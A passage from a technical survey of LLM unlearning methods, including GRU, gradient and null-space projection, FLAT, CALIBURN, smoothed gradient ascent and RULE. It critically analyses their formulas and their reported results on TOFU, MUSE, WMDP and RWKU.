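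The table shows results for Llama 2 7B on TOFU's 10 percent split, with forget quality converted back from logarithms. Utility before unlearning was 0.63.

| Forget method | Forget quality, without GRU | With GRU | Utility, without GRU | With GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Gradient difference | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.0002 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
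| NPO, cross-entropy retain loss | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| SimNPO, cross-entropy retain loss | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.55 | 0.62 |

GRU improved both scores in every row, but only the NPO versions reached a forget quality of 0.05. Gradient ascent with GRU still halved the model's utility, even though GRU had removed the predicted harm from each step.

Losses also remained large on the other benchmarks. Adding GRU to NPO with a retain loss raised the score on retained text from 23.6 to 30.7 when unlearning MUSE's books, compared with 69.4 before unlearning. On WMDP, adding GRU to the same method raised MMLU accuracy from 47.2 to 50.3 percent, compared with 58.1 percent before unlearning. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was close to guessing with and without GRU.

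The length limit doesn't explain these gains. On TOFU's 5 percent split, gradient ascent with only the length limit had a utility of 0.00, compared with 0.51 under GRU. Tuning may explain part of the gains. Wang and colleagues searched 12 values of γ and 7 of τ, often choosing different settings for different forget methods, while the versions without GRU had neither setting to tune.

They also compared methods at equal utility, by averaging each unlearned model's parameters with the original's. On the smaller Phi-1.5 and the 5 percent split, with utility held at 95 percent of its original level, GRU raised NPO's forget quality from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁶. Even when utility was allowed to fall to 85 percent, the best result with GRU was only about 0.0002. GRU therefore gets more forgetting for the same loss of utility, but in this test its forget quality remained far below the retrained model's.

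Wang and colleagues report no running times. When GRU trains the whole model, the running average takes about as much memory as a frozen copy of the model, because it stores one number per parameter. GRU must also compute the retain gradient separately, which adds a pass over retain data if the forget method would otherwise use none.

### Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning

Projecting against an average gradient can hide harm to individual answers. Suppose two retain examples have gradients (1, 2) and (−1, 2), which average to (0, 2). The projected update (3, 0) leaves their average loss unchanged, but with a learning rate of 0.01 it lowers the first example's loss by 0.03 and raises the second's by 0.03.

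Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, address this by making the forget update orthogonal to several retain gradients at once. If $P$ is the projection onto the space those gradients span, the basic update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\rho\,\big((I-P)\,g_f+P\,g_r\big)$$

where ρ is the step size and $I$ leaves a vector unchanged. The first term keeps only the part of the forget gradient that is orthogonal to the retain gradients. The second continues ordinary training on retain data, whereas GRU uses the retain gradient only to correct the forget step.

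In the example, the two retain gradients span the whole plane, so nothing remains of the forget gradient. A language model has far more directions, but each additional protected direction either shortens the forget step or leaves it unchanged.

#### The guarantee and its approximations

Zhou and colleagues show that an update has no first-order effect on any retain example exactly when it is orthogonal to all their gradients. Curvature can still raise the retain loss. Without the second term of the update, the increase in one step is at most

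$$\frac{L_r}{2}\,\rho^2\,\lVert(I-P)g_f\rVert^2$$

where $L_r$ limits the curvature of the retain loss. For the update (3, 0) with ρ = 0.01 and $L_r$ = 10, the limit is 0.0045. Over 100 such steps, the harm could add up to 0.45. Halving the step size cuts the limit for each step to a quarter, but covering the same distance takes twice as many steps, so the total falls only by half.

The optimiser can also undo the orthogonality, because Adam and AdamW rescale each parameter's step separately. For example, the update (2, −1) is orthogonal to the retain gradient (1, 2), but if the optimiser halves the first entry, the update becomes (1, −1). Its inner product with the retain gradient is then −1, so subtracting it from the parameters raises the retain loss. GRU's experiments used AdamW, although its derivation assumes plain gradient steps.

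Zhou and colleagues therefore measure orthogonality after this rescaling. They give two versions of the correction, one based on $1/\sqrt v$ and one on $1/v$, where $v$ is Adam's running average of the squared gradient. Only the first matches Adam's rescaling. Adam also mixes in gradients from earlier steps, so even with that version the final step may not be exactly orthogonal.

The practical version makes further approximations. It builds the protected space from small retain batches, using the gradient of the KL divergence from the frozen original model, so it needs both retain data and a reference model. It projects gradients only in the last few layers, the final normalisation and the output layer. The error grows with the angle between the sampled space and the space of all retain gradients.

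An additional rule seems to work against the method's purpose. It restores some of the removed forget gradient when the forget and retain gradients have components of opposite sign along a protected direction. Zhou and colleagues write that this lowers the retain loss, but under their update formula it raises that loss. In the first example, the rule would restore the harmful component (0, −1). Zhou and colleagues limit the size of the restored part and acknowledge elsewhere that such rules may invalidate the guarantee.

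#### Results

They tested eight forget methods on three Llama 3 models and three TOFU splits, for 72 combinations. Their main measure, extraction strength, is how easily a model can be made to reproduce an answer. It should be low for forget answers and high for retain answers.

Adding the projection improved retain extraction strength in 66 combinations and utility in 62. Forgetting improved in 38 combinations, stayed the same in 13 and got worse in 21. In 29 combinations, none of these three measures got worse, and neither did the result of a privacy test. The table shows four of the methods on Llama 3.2 3B, with 5 percent of the authors to be forgotten. In each cell, the first number is without the projection and the second is with it.

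| Forget method | Forget extraction | Retain extraction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.033 / 0.033 | 0.227 / 0.312 | 0.50 / 0.58 |
| DPO | 0.197 / 0.206 | 0.310 / 0.323 | 0.10 / 0.19 |
| NPO | 0.060 / 0.063 | 0.145 / 0.133 | 0.48 / 0.43 |
| SimNPO | 0.247 / 0.109 | 0.607 / 0.798 | 0.63 / 0.67 |

SimNPO improved and NPO got slightly worse on all three measures in the table. Before unlearning, extraction strength was 0.887 on forget answers and 0.846 on retain answers, so SimNPO with projection kept most of the retained answers.

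The projection can also protect utility by preventing forgetting. A weighted form of gradient ascent lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 44.5 to 24.6 percent, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 58.5 to 25.5 percent. With the projection, MMLU accuracy was 55.0 percent, but cybersecurity accuracy was 38.2 percent, so the projection prevented about two-thirds of the forgetting. On MUSE's books, gradient difference scored 0.0 on retained text with and without the projection.

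Protecting more directions made little difference. In a test of SimNPO on a 1-billion-parameter model, forget extraction strength fell from 0.28 to 0.12 whether the method kept 1, 8 or 32 retain directions for each group of parameters. The gains therefore may not depend on protecting many examples individually. Running time rose from 226 seconds to between 229 and 233, and peak memory rose by less than 5 percent. Zhou and colleagues don't report running time or memory for their larger models.

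### SAGO

*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats retention as the main task and forgetting as secondary. It adapts PCGrad, a standard projection method for training a model on several tasks, and proposes a new method, SAGO. Both keep the combined update from pointing against the retain gradient, and SAGO also uses the signs of the gradients to align the update more closely with that gradient.

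On WMDP's biology data, with SimNPO and a retain loss, they report how much of the original model's MMLU performance each version recovered:

| Way of combining the gradients | MMLU recovery |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 44.6% |
| PCGrad | 94.0% |
| SAGO | 96.0% |

If recovery means accuracy divided by the original model's accuracy, a model that started at 58 percent would score about 26 percent with the ordinary sum, which is close to guessing. It would score about 55 percent with PCGrad and 56 percent with SAGO. On that reading, the ordinary sum left little of the model's measured general knowledge, and nearly all the improvement came from PCGrad's standard projection.

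Xiao and colleagues describe forgetting as "comparable" across the methods, so it may still differ slightly. A small difference would barely affect the gap of almost 50 points between the ordinary sum and PCGrad, but a slightly weaker forget step could explain SAGO's two-point lead over PCGrad. Closer alignment with the retain gradient is not an advantage in itself, because an update that follows that gradient exactly is ordinary training on retain data.

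They conclude that the key to reducing the trade-off is changing the geometry of the gradients rather than rebalancing the losses. These approaches overlap in the case of simple projection, because projecting against one retain gradient is equivalent to choosing a new loss weight at each step. Their result is therefore better evidence against using a fixed weight than against weighting in general.

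### Null-space projection

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies projection to activations instead of gradients. Its method, UUE, inserts a small module called an adapter into each of several middle layers and freezes the original parameters. Each adapter multiplies the layer's activations by a matrix that initially leaves them unchanged. Unlearning adds an update $E$ to this matrix.

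Let $H_R$ be a matrix whose columns are the activations for all tokens in the retain texts. The update has no effect on them if $EH_R=0$. Suppose every retain activation has the form $(a,0)$ and a forget activation is $(3,1)$. The adapter can then respond only to the second number, which is always zero on retain data, and change the forget activation without affecting the retain activations.

Real retain activations rarely leave any direction completely unused. UUE therefore computes $H_RH_R^\top$, whose eigenvalues show how strongly the retain data uses each direction, and allows updates only in directions with eigenvalues below a threshold γ. If $N$ is the projection onto these directions, then

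$$\lVert ENH_R\rVert_F\le\sqrt{\gamma}\,\lVert EN\rVert_F$$

The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm. With γ at 0.01, an update of size 1 changes the retain activations by at most 0.1 in total. Unlike the guarantee for gradient projection, this limit doesn't require a small update, because the adapter is linear. But the limit covers only the sampled texts and the activations at one layer, and later layers can amplify a small change.

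To choose the forget update, UUE first finds a change to each forget activation that would make the old answer more likely. It then pushes the activation towards the negative of the result. The loss is a squared distance with a penalty on the size of the update, so UUE can compute its minimum directly. A variant, UUE-L, uses smaller matrices and finds its solution iteratively.

#### Retain data and results

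Wang and colleagues assume that the complete retain set is unavailable and replace it with a mixture of related and general text. For TOFU, they use text about the remaining fictitious authors and Wikipedia text. For WMDP, they propose harmless academic papers as the related text, but describe the retain set as Wikipedia text alone.

The table shows results for Llama 2 7B when forgetting 5 percent of TOFU's authors. The overlap columns give ROUGE-L scores.

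| Model | Forget quality | Overlap on forget answers | Overlap on retain answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Retrained model | 1 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| NPO | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Template answers | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| UUE | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| UUE-L | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

UUE removed more of the forget answers than NPO and kept far more of the retain answers, but it did only slightly better than template answers. Its forget quality was still almost zero, which means its truth ratios were easy to distinguish from the retrained model's. Some of its replies were incoherent, such as "I can't reliably the birthplace."

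UUE lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology questions from 64.5 to 37.0 percent and on MMLU from 60.8 to 48.7 percent. RMU did worse on both measures here, with 40.9 percent on biology and 42.4 percent on MMLU. But it did much better on the same model in the tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues, so UUE's lead over this weak baseline is hard to interpret. On the larger Yi-34B, UUE reduced MMLU accuracy only from 72.6 to 71.0 percent, but biology accuracy was still 45.2 percent.

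In further tests on Phi-1.5, removing projection lowered utility, overlap on retain answers and forget quality. Raising γ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered utility from 0.520 to 0.504 without improving forgetting. Moderately reducing the amount of Wikipedia text barely changed the results, but utility fell when only a small amount remained.

UUE also ran faster than any of the older methods in the comparison. Finding the allowed directions and the forget targets took most of that time, while computing the adapter update took 5.5 percent. The adapters are easy to remove, so a developer can reverse the change. Anyone else who has the model files and can detach the adapters can also restore the original model, including the knowledge it was supposed to forget.

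### Limits and priorities instead of a fixed weight

Projection tries to prevent harm at each step. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, instead set a limit on the retain loss and minimise the forget loss within it:

$$\min_\theta F(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(\theta)\le(1+\alpha)\,R(\theta_0)$$

$\theta_0$ stands for the original parameters, and α is the relative increase in retain loss that the developer accepts. If the retain loss starts at 0.10 and α is 0.2, the limit is 0.12. They argue that lowering the retain loss below its starting level is unnecessary and can make the model overfit the retain data.

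Their algorithm enforces the limit by adjusting the weight λ. After an initial period with a fixed weight, it alternates a step on the model with

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta_\lambda\,(R(\theta)-\varepsilon)\big)$$

where ε is the limit and $\eta_\lambda$ controls how fast the weight changes. Suppose λ is 1 and $\eta_\lambda$ is 5. With the limit at 0.12, a retain loss of 0.20 raises the weight to 1.4, and a retain loss of 0.10 lowers it to 0.9. The method can therefore accept some harm in one step and repair it later, whereas GRU tries to avoid any first-order harm.

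The retain loss can still exceed the limit during training, because the weight rises only after that happens. Entesari and colleagues assume in their theory that the losses are convex in the model's predictions, and they acknowledge that the theory may not strictly hold for a real model's parameters. Because the limit applies to the average retain loss, the model can also forget individual facts without exceeding it. If 99 retain answers have a loss of 0.10 and one has a loss of 2.1, the average is 0.12.

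Entesari and colleagues report that their method matches or exceeds earlier ones on TOFU and MUSE. The method also uses a new forget loss that pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability, so comparisons with older methods don't isolate the effect of the limit.

The bi-level method of Reisizadeh and colleagues prioritizes forgetting instead of setting a limit, and lowers the retain loss only as far as it can without interfering with forgetting. It reverses the usual projection by removing the part of the retain gradient that conflicts with the forget gradient. The table shows the result of each rule on the first example, with $g_f=(3,-1)$, $g_r=(0,2)$, a learning rate of 0.01 and equal weights where a rule adds two gradients.

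| Rule | Update | Change in forget loss | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gradient alone | (3, −1) | −0.10 | +0.02 |
| Ordinary sum | (3, 1) | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| GRU | (3, 0) | −0.09 | 0 |
| Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning, basic update | (3, 2) | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Forgetting first | (3.6, 0.8) | −0.10 | −0.016 |

Putting forgetting first looks best here because the conflict is mild. If the gradients were more strongly opposed, such as (−3, −1) and (2, −1), the same rule would still lower the forget loss by 0.10, but it would raise the retain loss by 0.025. GRU would avoid that increase but lower the forget loss by only half as much. A developer who has to remove someone's private data may accept the higher retain loss, while one who must avoid damaging a working product may prefer GRU.

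## Unlearning without retain data or a reference model

Gradient projection needs retain data to identify which part of an update would reduce utility. A developer who has only the trained model and the text to be removed needs another way to limit the damage. FLAT and CALIBURN rely on the shape of the forget loss, while other methods generate text to replace the retain data.

### How FLAT works

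FLAT (Forget data only Loss AdjustmenT), the method of Wang and colleagues, trains a model away from each old answer and towards a replacement. The developer first pairs every forget question $x$ with a template answer $y_e$, which can be "I don't know" or an unrelated reply. For both the template and the old answer $y_f$, the training program then computes the average probability that the model gives to the answer's tokens:

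$$P(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}p_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

The last step is to choose a loss that widens the gap between the two averages. Wang and colleagues derive it from f-divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are, which includes KL divergence. Each one equals the largest value that a certain difference of averages can reach:

$$\mathrm{Div}(D_e\,\|\,D_f)=\sup_g\Big(\mathbb{E}_{D_e}[g(Z_e)]-\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[f^*(g(Z_f))]\Big)$$

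$D_e$ contains the forget questions with template answers and $D_f$ the same questions with the old answers. $Z_e$ and $Z_f$ measure how the model responds to each pair, $g$ is a scoring function, and $f^*$ is a function fixed by the choice of divergence. FLAT uses a known formula $g^*$ for the scoring function, applies it to the average probabilities, and minimises the negative of the result:

$$L=-g^*(P_e)+f^*(g^*(P_f))$$

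For total variation, one of the four divergences tested, this becomes

$$L_{\text{TV}}=\tfrac12\big(\tanh P_f-\tanh P_e\big)$$

As its input goes from 0 to 1, tanh rises from 0 to about 0.76. If the old answer has an average probability of 0.9 and the template 0.2, the loss is ½ × (0.716 − 0.197) ≈ 0.26. Once training has changed these probabilities to 0.1 and 0.8, the loss is ½ × (0.100 − 0.664) ≈ −0.28. Unlike gradient ascent, FLAT has a lower limit on its loss, at about −0.38.

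FLAT's gradient also shrinks as an answer becomes unlikely, because its loss uses the answer's probability rather than the logarithm of that probability. Under gradient ascent, the gradient on the answer's logit grows instead. With FLAT's total-variation loss, the gradient on a one-token answer's logit falls from about 0.1 when the answer's probability is 0.5 to 0.00005 when it is 0.0001.

The same fading slows the learning of the template. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of "I don't know" probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9. The average is 0.60, which scores well under the loss, although the model would almost never begin its reply with "I". Training barely raises that first probability because it is so small.

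Wang and colleagues describe the divergence as giving the two parts of the loss optimal weights, but the weights depend on the divergence chosen. Total variation gives forgetting a weight of 0.24 when the old answer's average probability is 0.9, and 0.50 when it is 0.1. The KL version, $-P_e+e^{P_f-1}$, gives more weight at the higher probability, with 0.90 and 0.41 respectively. Their theorem shows only that the estimated divergence approaches the true one as the number of forget examples grows. It doesn't bound the loss of utility, and it doesn't cover total variation because it assumes a smooth, strongly convex divergence function.

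### Results on three benchmarks

In their first test, Wang and colleagues tried to make OPT-2.7B forget a Harry Potter book. They scored each model's continuations of the book with BLEU and ROUGE-L, then added up the differences from the scores of a model never fine-tuned on it. This gap was 1.53 before unlearning. NPO reduced it the most, to 1.26, and FLAT's KL version reduced it to 1.32, so each closed less than a fifth of the gap.

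FLAT preserved more utility than NPO. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 15.5, almost the same as before unlearning, while NPO's was 19.7. Lower perplexity means a model predicts the text better. Average accuracy on nine general benchmarks differed by only half a point.

On TOFU's 1 percent split, the differences between methods on Llama 2 7B were small:

| Method | Forget quality | Utility | Word overlap on retain answers |
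|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.000004 | 0.635 | 0.983 |
| Retrained model | 1 | 0.627 | 0.983 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.014 | 0.633 | 0.901 |
| NPO | 0.007 | 0.632 | 0.895 |
| Template answers | 0.054 | 0.631 | 0.881 |
| LLMU | 0.054 | 0.634 | 0.887 |
| DPO | 0.054 | 0.636 | 0.885 |
| FLAT, total variation | 0.054 | 0.637 | 0.883 |
| FLAT, KL | 0.029 | 0.639 | 0.875 |

FLAT had the highest utility, but every other method was within 0.01 of it, and it kept slightly less of the retain answers than NPO did. Three older methods matched its forget quality. With 40 forget questions, the gap that the test measures changes in steps of 1/40. FLAT's p-value of 0.054 corresponds to a gap of 12/40 and NPO's 0.007 to a gap of 15/40, a difference of three questions.

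Results on the smaller models were mixed. On Phi-1.5, template answers and LLMU reached a forget quality of 0.029, twice FLAT's best. On OPT-2.7B, gradient ascent had the best forget quality, 0.27, with a utility of 0.46. Several other methods on that model had the same forget quality, 0.054, so their utilities can be compared directly. Utility was 0.496 for FLAT's Jensen-Shannon version, 0.491 for gradient difference, 0.479 for NPO and 0.426 for DPO.

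The best evidence for FLAT comes from MUSE's news articles:

| Method | Continuing forgotten text | Questions on forgotten text | Questions on retained text | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 109.4 |
| KL minimisation | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | −96.1 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8 |
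| FLAT, Jensen-Shannon | 1.9 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 47.1 |
| FLAT, total variation | 1.7 | 13.6 | 31.8 | 45.4 |
| FLAT, Pearson | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 26.8 |
| FLAT, KL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 58.9 |

The Jensen-Shannon version came close to the retrained model on questions about the forgotten text. It kept nearly as much as NPO with a retain loss, which forgot far less, but it still lost 17 points on the retained text. Every method left signs of the forgotten articles or of their removal, as measured by the privacy score, which comes from a membership inference test and should be near zero.

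The four versions of FLAT differ only in the divergence they use, yet their scores on retained material range from 0.0 to 38.5. The KL version, which kept the most utility on TOFU, collapsed here. A developer could discover this only by testing the model on retained material, so a method that trains without retain data can still need some to choose its settings.

### Does leaving out retain data help?

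These comparisons don't test FLAT's claim about blurring (see "Why similar answers blur what is forgotten and what is kept"), but one experiment on TOFU's 1 percent split helps separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. Wang and colleagues replaced the templates in FLAT's KL loss with retain examples and compared the result with gradient difference, which uses the same data.

| Version | Overlap on forget answers | Overlap on retain answers | Overlap on world facts |
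|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, retain data | 0.477 | 0.891 | 0.872 |
| FLAT, retain data | 0.449 | 0.924 | 0.883 |
| FLAT, template answers | 0.520 | 0.875 | 0.906 |

With the same data, training with FLAT's loss made the model forget more of what it was meant to forget and retain more of the rest than training with gradient difference. FLAT also did better on both forget and retain answers when it used retain data instead of templates, though it did slightly worse on world facts. The experiment therefore supports using FLAT's loss but gives no reason to leave out the retain data.

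The case for dropping the frozen reference model is a little stronger. When Wang and colleagues removed it from DPO, overlap on forget answers fell from 0.586 to 0.402, close to the retrained model's 0.408, while overlap on retain answers fell only from 0.885 to 0.874. Part of the gain may come from a larger gradient weight. At the first step, DPO's weight is one half with the frozen model, but close to 1 without it if the model strongly prefers the old answer.

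With the total-variation loss, replacing the "I don't know" template with randomly chosen ordinary replies raised overlap on retain answers from 0.883 to 0.958 but lowered forget quality from 0.054 to 0.007. This is consistent with refusals spreading to similar questions.

### CALIBURN

NPO decides how hard to push by comparing an answer's probability with its probability under the frozen model. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, object that the comparison becomes less informative as the model moves away from its starting point. They use the current model's own confidence instead. If $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token of a forget answer, their loss for that token simplifies to

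$$L_i=\log\Big(1+\Big(\frac{p_i}{1-\hat p_i}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)$$

The full loss averages this over each answer's tokens and then over the forget set. Here $\hat p_i$ has the same value as $p_i$, but the training program treats it as a constant when it computes the gradient. The update is then gradient ascent with each token multiplied by $1/|y|$ and by the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\beta\,p_i^{\beta}}{p_i^{\beta}+(1-p_i)^{\beta}}$$

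Yang and colleagues present $1-\hat p_i$ as a reference policy, but it isn't a second model. Over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens these values would add up to 31,999, not 1. In practice the fraction is simply the odds that the model gives to the token. With β = 2, the weight has the following effect:

| Token probability | Gradient ascent's push on the raw score | Weight | CALIBURN's push |
|---|---|---|---|
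| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.98 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

Tokens that the model still predicts strongly get larger weights, while those that have become unlikely are hardly changed. The update is strongest at a probability of about 0.6, because gradient ascent hardly moves a token that is nearly certain. With β = 1, the weight equals $p_i$ and the update lowers the average token probability, so its gradient matches that of the forget term in FLAT's loss, apart from that term's changing weight.

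A token's probability doesn't show why it is likely. In "was born in Kuwait City", the model may give the highest probability to "in", which it needs for other answers, and CALIBURN cannot protect that word. Yang and colleagues show one Harry Potter answer in which CALIBURN lowers the probability of "magical" more than that of neighbouring words, while NPO lowers all the words more evenly. This single example is weak evidence that CALIBURN generally finds the right words.

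#### Results on WMDP

Yang and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity texts from Zephyr-7B separately, so each domain has its own MMLU score. They tried several settings for every method and reported the best.

| Method | Retain data | Biology | MMLU | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 63.7 | 58.1 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| RMU | Yes | 31.9 | 57.2 | 26.9 | 57.8 |
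| RMU, forget data alone | No | 25.8 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 25.5 |
| Gradient ascent | No | 24.7 | 25.3 | 33.8 | 48.8 |
| NPO | No | 62.7 | 56.9 | 36.9 | 55.3 |
| SimNPO | No | 27.1 | 47.4 | 34.2 | 54.3 |
| FLAT | No | 25.6 | 27.2 | 24.5 | 23.2 |
| CALIBURN | No | 28.4 | 51.4 | 28.7 | 53.0 |

Among the methods without retain data, CALIBURN best balanced forgetting and utility, but it lost 6.7 points of MMLU accuracy on the biology task, compared with 0.9 for RMU with retain data. Yang and colleagues consider utility preserved if MMLU accuracy falls by no more than 15 percent, which would allow a fall to 49.4.

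FLAT reduced MMLU accuracy to roughly the level of guessing on both tasks. FLAT's good utility on TOFU doesn't carry over to these tasks because they use long technical documents instead of short questions. These results also come from a rival method's paper, so FLAT may have been tuned less carefully than its inventors would have tuned it.

In the two rows for RMU, removing the retain data lowers biology accuracy by another six points and MMLU accuracy from 57.2 to 25.5 percent. Six points of additional forgetting can't plausibly account for an MMLU loss of more than 30 points.

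#### Results on the Harry Potter books

For this test, Yang and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B and enlarged MUSE's 100 questions about the books with 400 more.

| Method | Questions about the books | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 40.0 | 60.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 24.9 |
| NPO | 25.2 | 54.8 |
| SimNPO | 6.9 | 51.8 |
| FLAT | 5.4 | 50.1 |
| CALIBURN | 2.3 | 52.2 |
| CALIBURN with a KL retain loss | 0.0 | 59.5 |
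| CALIBURN, trained on 132 question-answer pairs | 0.7 | 59.1 |

CALIBURN's lead over SimNPO is small here. Adding a retain loss improved both scores, which is further evidence against the idea that retain data hinders forgetting.

Training on 132 short questions and answers instead of the full books helped about as much as the retain loss. The books are mostly ordinary English sentences, and unlearning them token by token may cause the damage to general ability. If so, a developer without retain data could gain more from rewriting the forget set than from changing the loss.

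With these short questions, Yang and colleagues also tested the method's two parts separately. Using the frozen model in place of the model's own confidence left a score of 21.2 on questions about the books, and averaging over whole answers instead of treating tokens separately left 35.0. Both variants had an MMLU accuracy of about 60, one point above the full method, so the main difference was that they forgot less. The comparison shows that CALIBURN forgets faster under these settings, but it does not show that CALIBURN preserves more utility at the same level of forgetting.

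MMLU is the only measure of utility in these tests, so the tests could miss damage to the model's writing or to its knowledge of other fantasy novels. CALIBURN's clearest practical advantage is lower memory use. Because it doesn't need the frozen model, its peak allocated memory was 12.1 percent lower than NPO's.

### Generated text in place of retain data

Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, give the model safe text to learn while it forgets. Their method, Smoothed Gradient Ascent, groups each forget example with $K-1$ "normal" examples on a related subject. A smoothing rate $r$ sets the weight of each, with a negative weight meaning that the model unlearns the text:

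$$w_{\text{forget}}=-\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{K}\,r\Big),\qquad w_{\text{normal}}=-\frac{r}{K}$$

With three normal examples and $r=-0.8$, the forget example has a weight of −1.6 and each normal example has a weight of 0.2. With $r=0$, the method is plain gradient ascent. By this formula, a positive $r$ would make the model unlearn the normal examples as well. A later formula in the paper reverses that sign, but the best forget quality on OPT-2.7B came from negative values of $r$, which fits the weights above.

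The normal examples come from outside the model being unlearned. On TOFU, they are the retain questions most similar to the forget question, with "I don't know" as a fallback. On MUSE and Harry Potter, GPT-4o-mini writes them. The main TOFU test thus uses retain data, although Pang and colleagues describe the method as requiring only forget data and generated normal data.

Another test, on TOFU, compared GPT-4o-mini's text directly with real retain data. On Llama 2 7B, replacing real data with generated text raised the best forget quality from 0.007 to 0.27 and utility from about 0.60 to 0.62. On Phi-1.5, it lowered forget quality from 0.10 to 0.007 and utility from 0.51 to at most 0.47. The preferred smoothing rate depended on the source of the text, so a developer would have to retune it whenever the source changes.

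Normal examples don't remove gradient ascent's main weakness, because the forget loss still has no limit and a negative smoothing rate strengthens it. On MUSE's news articles, the retained score fell from 55.2 to 1.9 after unlearning. On the Harry Potter task with Llama 2 7B, Smoothed Gradient Ascent had the smallest gap from the ideal of any method, at 0.08, compared with 0.20 for LLMU and 0.23 for FLAT. But its perplexity rose from 9.0 to 28.9, while theirs stayed at about 9.

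#### Questions near the boundary

Reinforcement unlearning generates questions that resemble the forget questions but that the model should still answer. *RULE* (2025) treats unlearning as learning when to refuse. *Replay What Matters* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RULE's two stages and proposes a successor, ReRULE.

The first stage trains the model to refuse forget questions. The second mixes these with boundary questions, which developers can create by replacing the target in a question with a neighbouring person or subject. The model writes several replies to each question, and a program scores them:

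- A reply to a forget question earns half a point for refusing and half for naming the subject it refuses to discuss.
- A reply to a boundary question earns half a point for not refusing and half if it overlaps enough with the original model's answer.

Training raises the probability of replies that score above the average for their question. If four replies score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the first becomes more likely and the last less likely. A KL penalty keeps the model close to a frozen copy from the end of the first stage.

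If all four replies to a question earn 1, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. Pang and colleagues found that many questions reach this state early, while replies to a group of harder ones keep earning low scores. ReRULE stores the replies to these harder questions and trains on them again later, adjusting for how far the model's probabilities have changed since. The model also learns nothing when every reply earns 0, so replay helps only where at least one reply scored higher than the rest.

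Both methods were tested on RWKU with Llama 3 8B. The forget score below covers direct, fill-in-the-blank and adversarial questions, and the retain score covers neighbouring facts.

| Method | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| NPO with a KL retain loss | 45.4 | 77.6 |
| SimNPO | 40.1 | 76.5 |
| First stage of RULE | 57.1 | 77.4 |
| RULE | 27.7 | 73.7 |
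| ReRULE | 24.2 | 74.1 |

RULE's second stage is meant to teach the model where to stop refusing. On this benchmark, it mostly increased forgetting, and retained knowledge fell by another 3.7 points. However, RULE used only about 12 percent of the forget tokens and 8 percent of the retain tokens that the older methods used.

On MUSE's books, ReRULE raised the retained score from RULE's 46.3 to 56.2, while replaying randomly chosen questions gave no improvement. ReRULE probably still lost more than 10 points, because the original model scored 67 to 69 on the books in other tests. The paper's table lists 55.2 for the original model, but that row is identical to the scores for MUSE's news articles. SimNPO with a cross-entropy retain loss kept 64.8, but it scored 23.4 on questions about the forgotten books, compared with 1.4 for ReRULE.

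*ASRU* (2026), a related method for models that also take images, samples its boundary questions from real retain data instead of using synthetic ones.

#### Which methods are forget-only

| Method | What training uses besides the trained model and forget data | Forget-only? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, SimNPO, CALIBURN | Nothing | Yes |
| NPO | A frozen copy of the trained model | Yes, but it needs a reference model |
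| FLAT | Template answers | Yes |
| Smoothed Gradient Ascent | Real retain examples, or text from GPT-4o-mini | No |
| RULE and ReRULE | Boundary questions, the original model's answers to them, and a frozen refusal model | No |

The methods in the last two rows replace the original retain data with a substitute, which helps developers who can't obtain the original. But the substitute still provides information about what the model should keep.

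### Why the trained model may not be enough

Suppose a simple learner receives positive examples on a number line and stores only the leftmost one. From {5, 6, 20} it stores 5, and from {5, 19, 20} it also stores 5. Retraining without 5 would give 6 in the first case and 19 in the second. A forget-only method receives the same model and the same request to remove 5 in both cases, which is not enough information to determine the right result.

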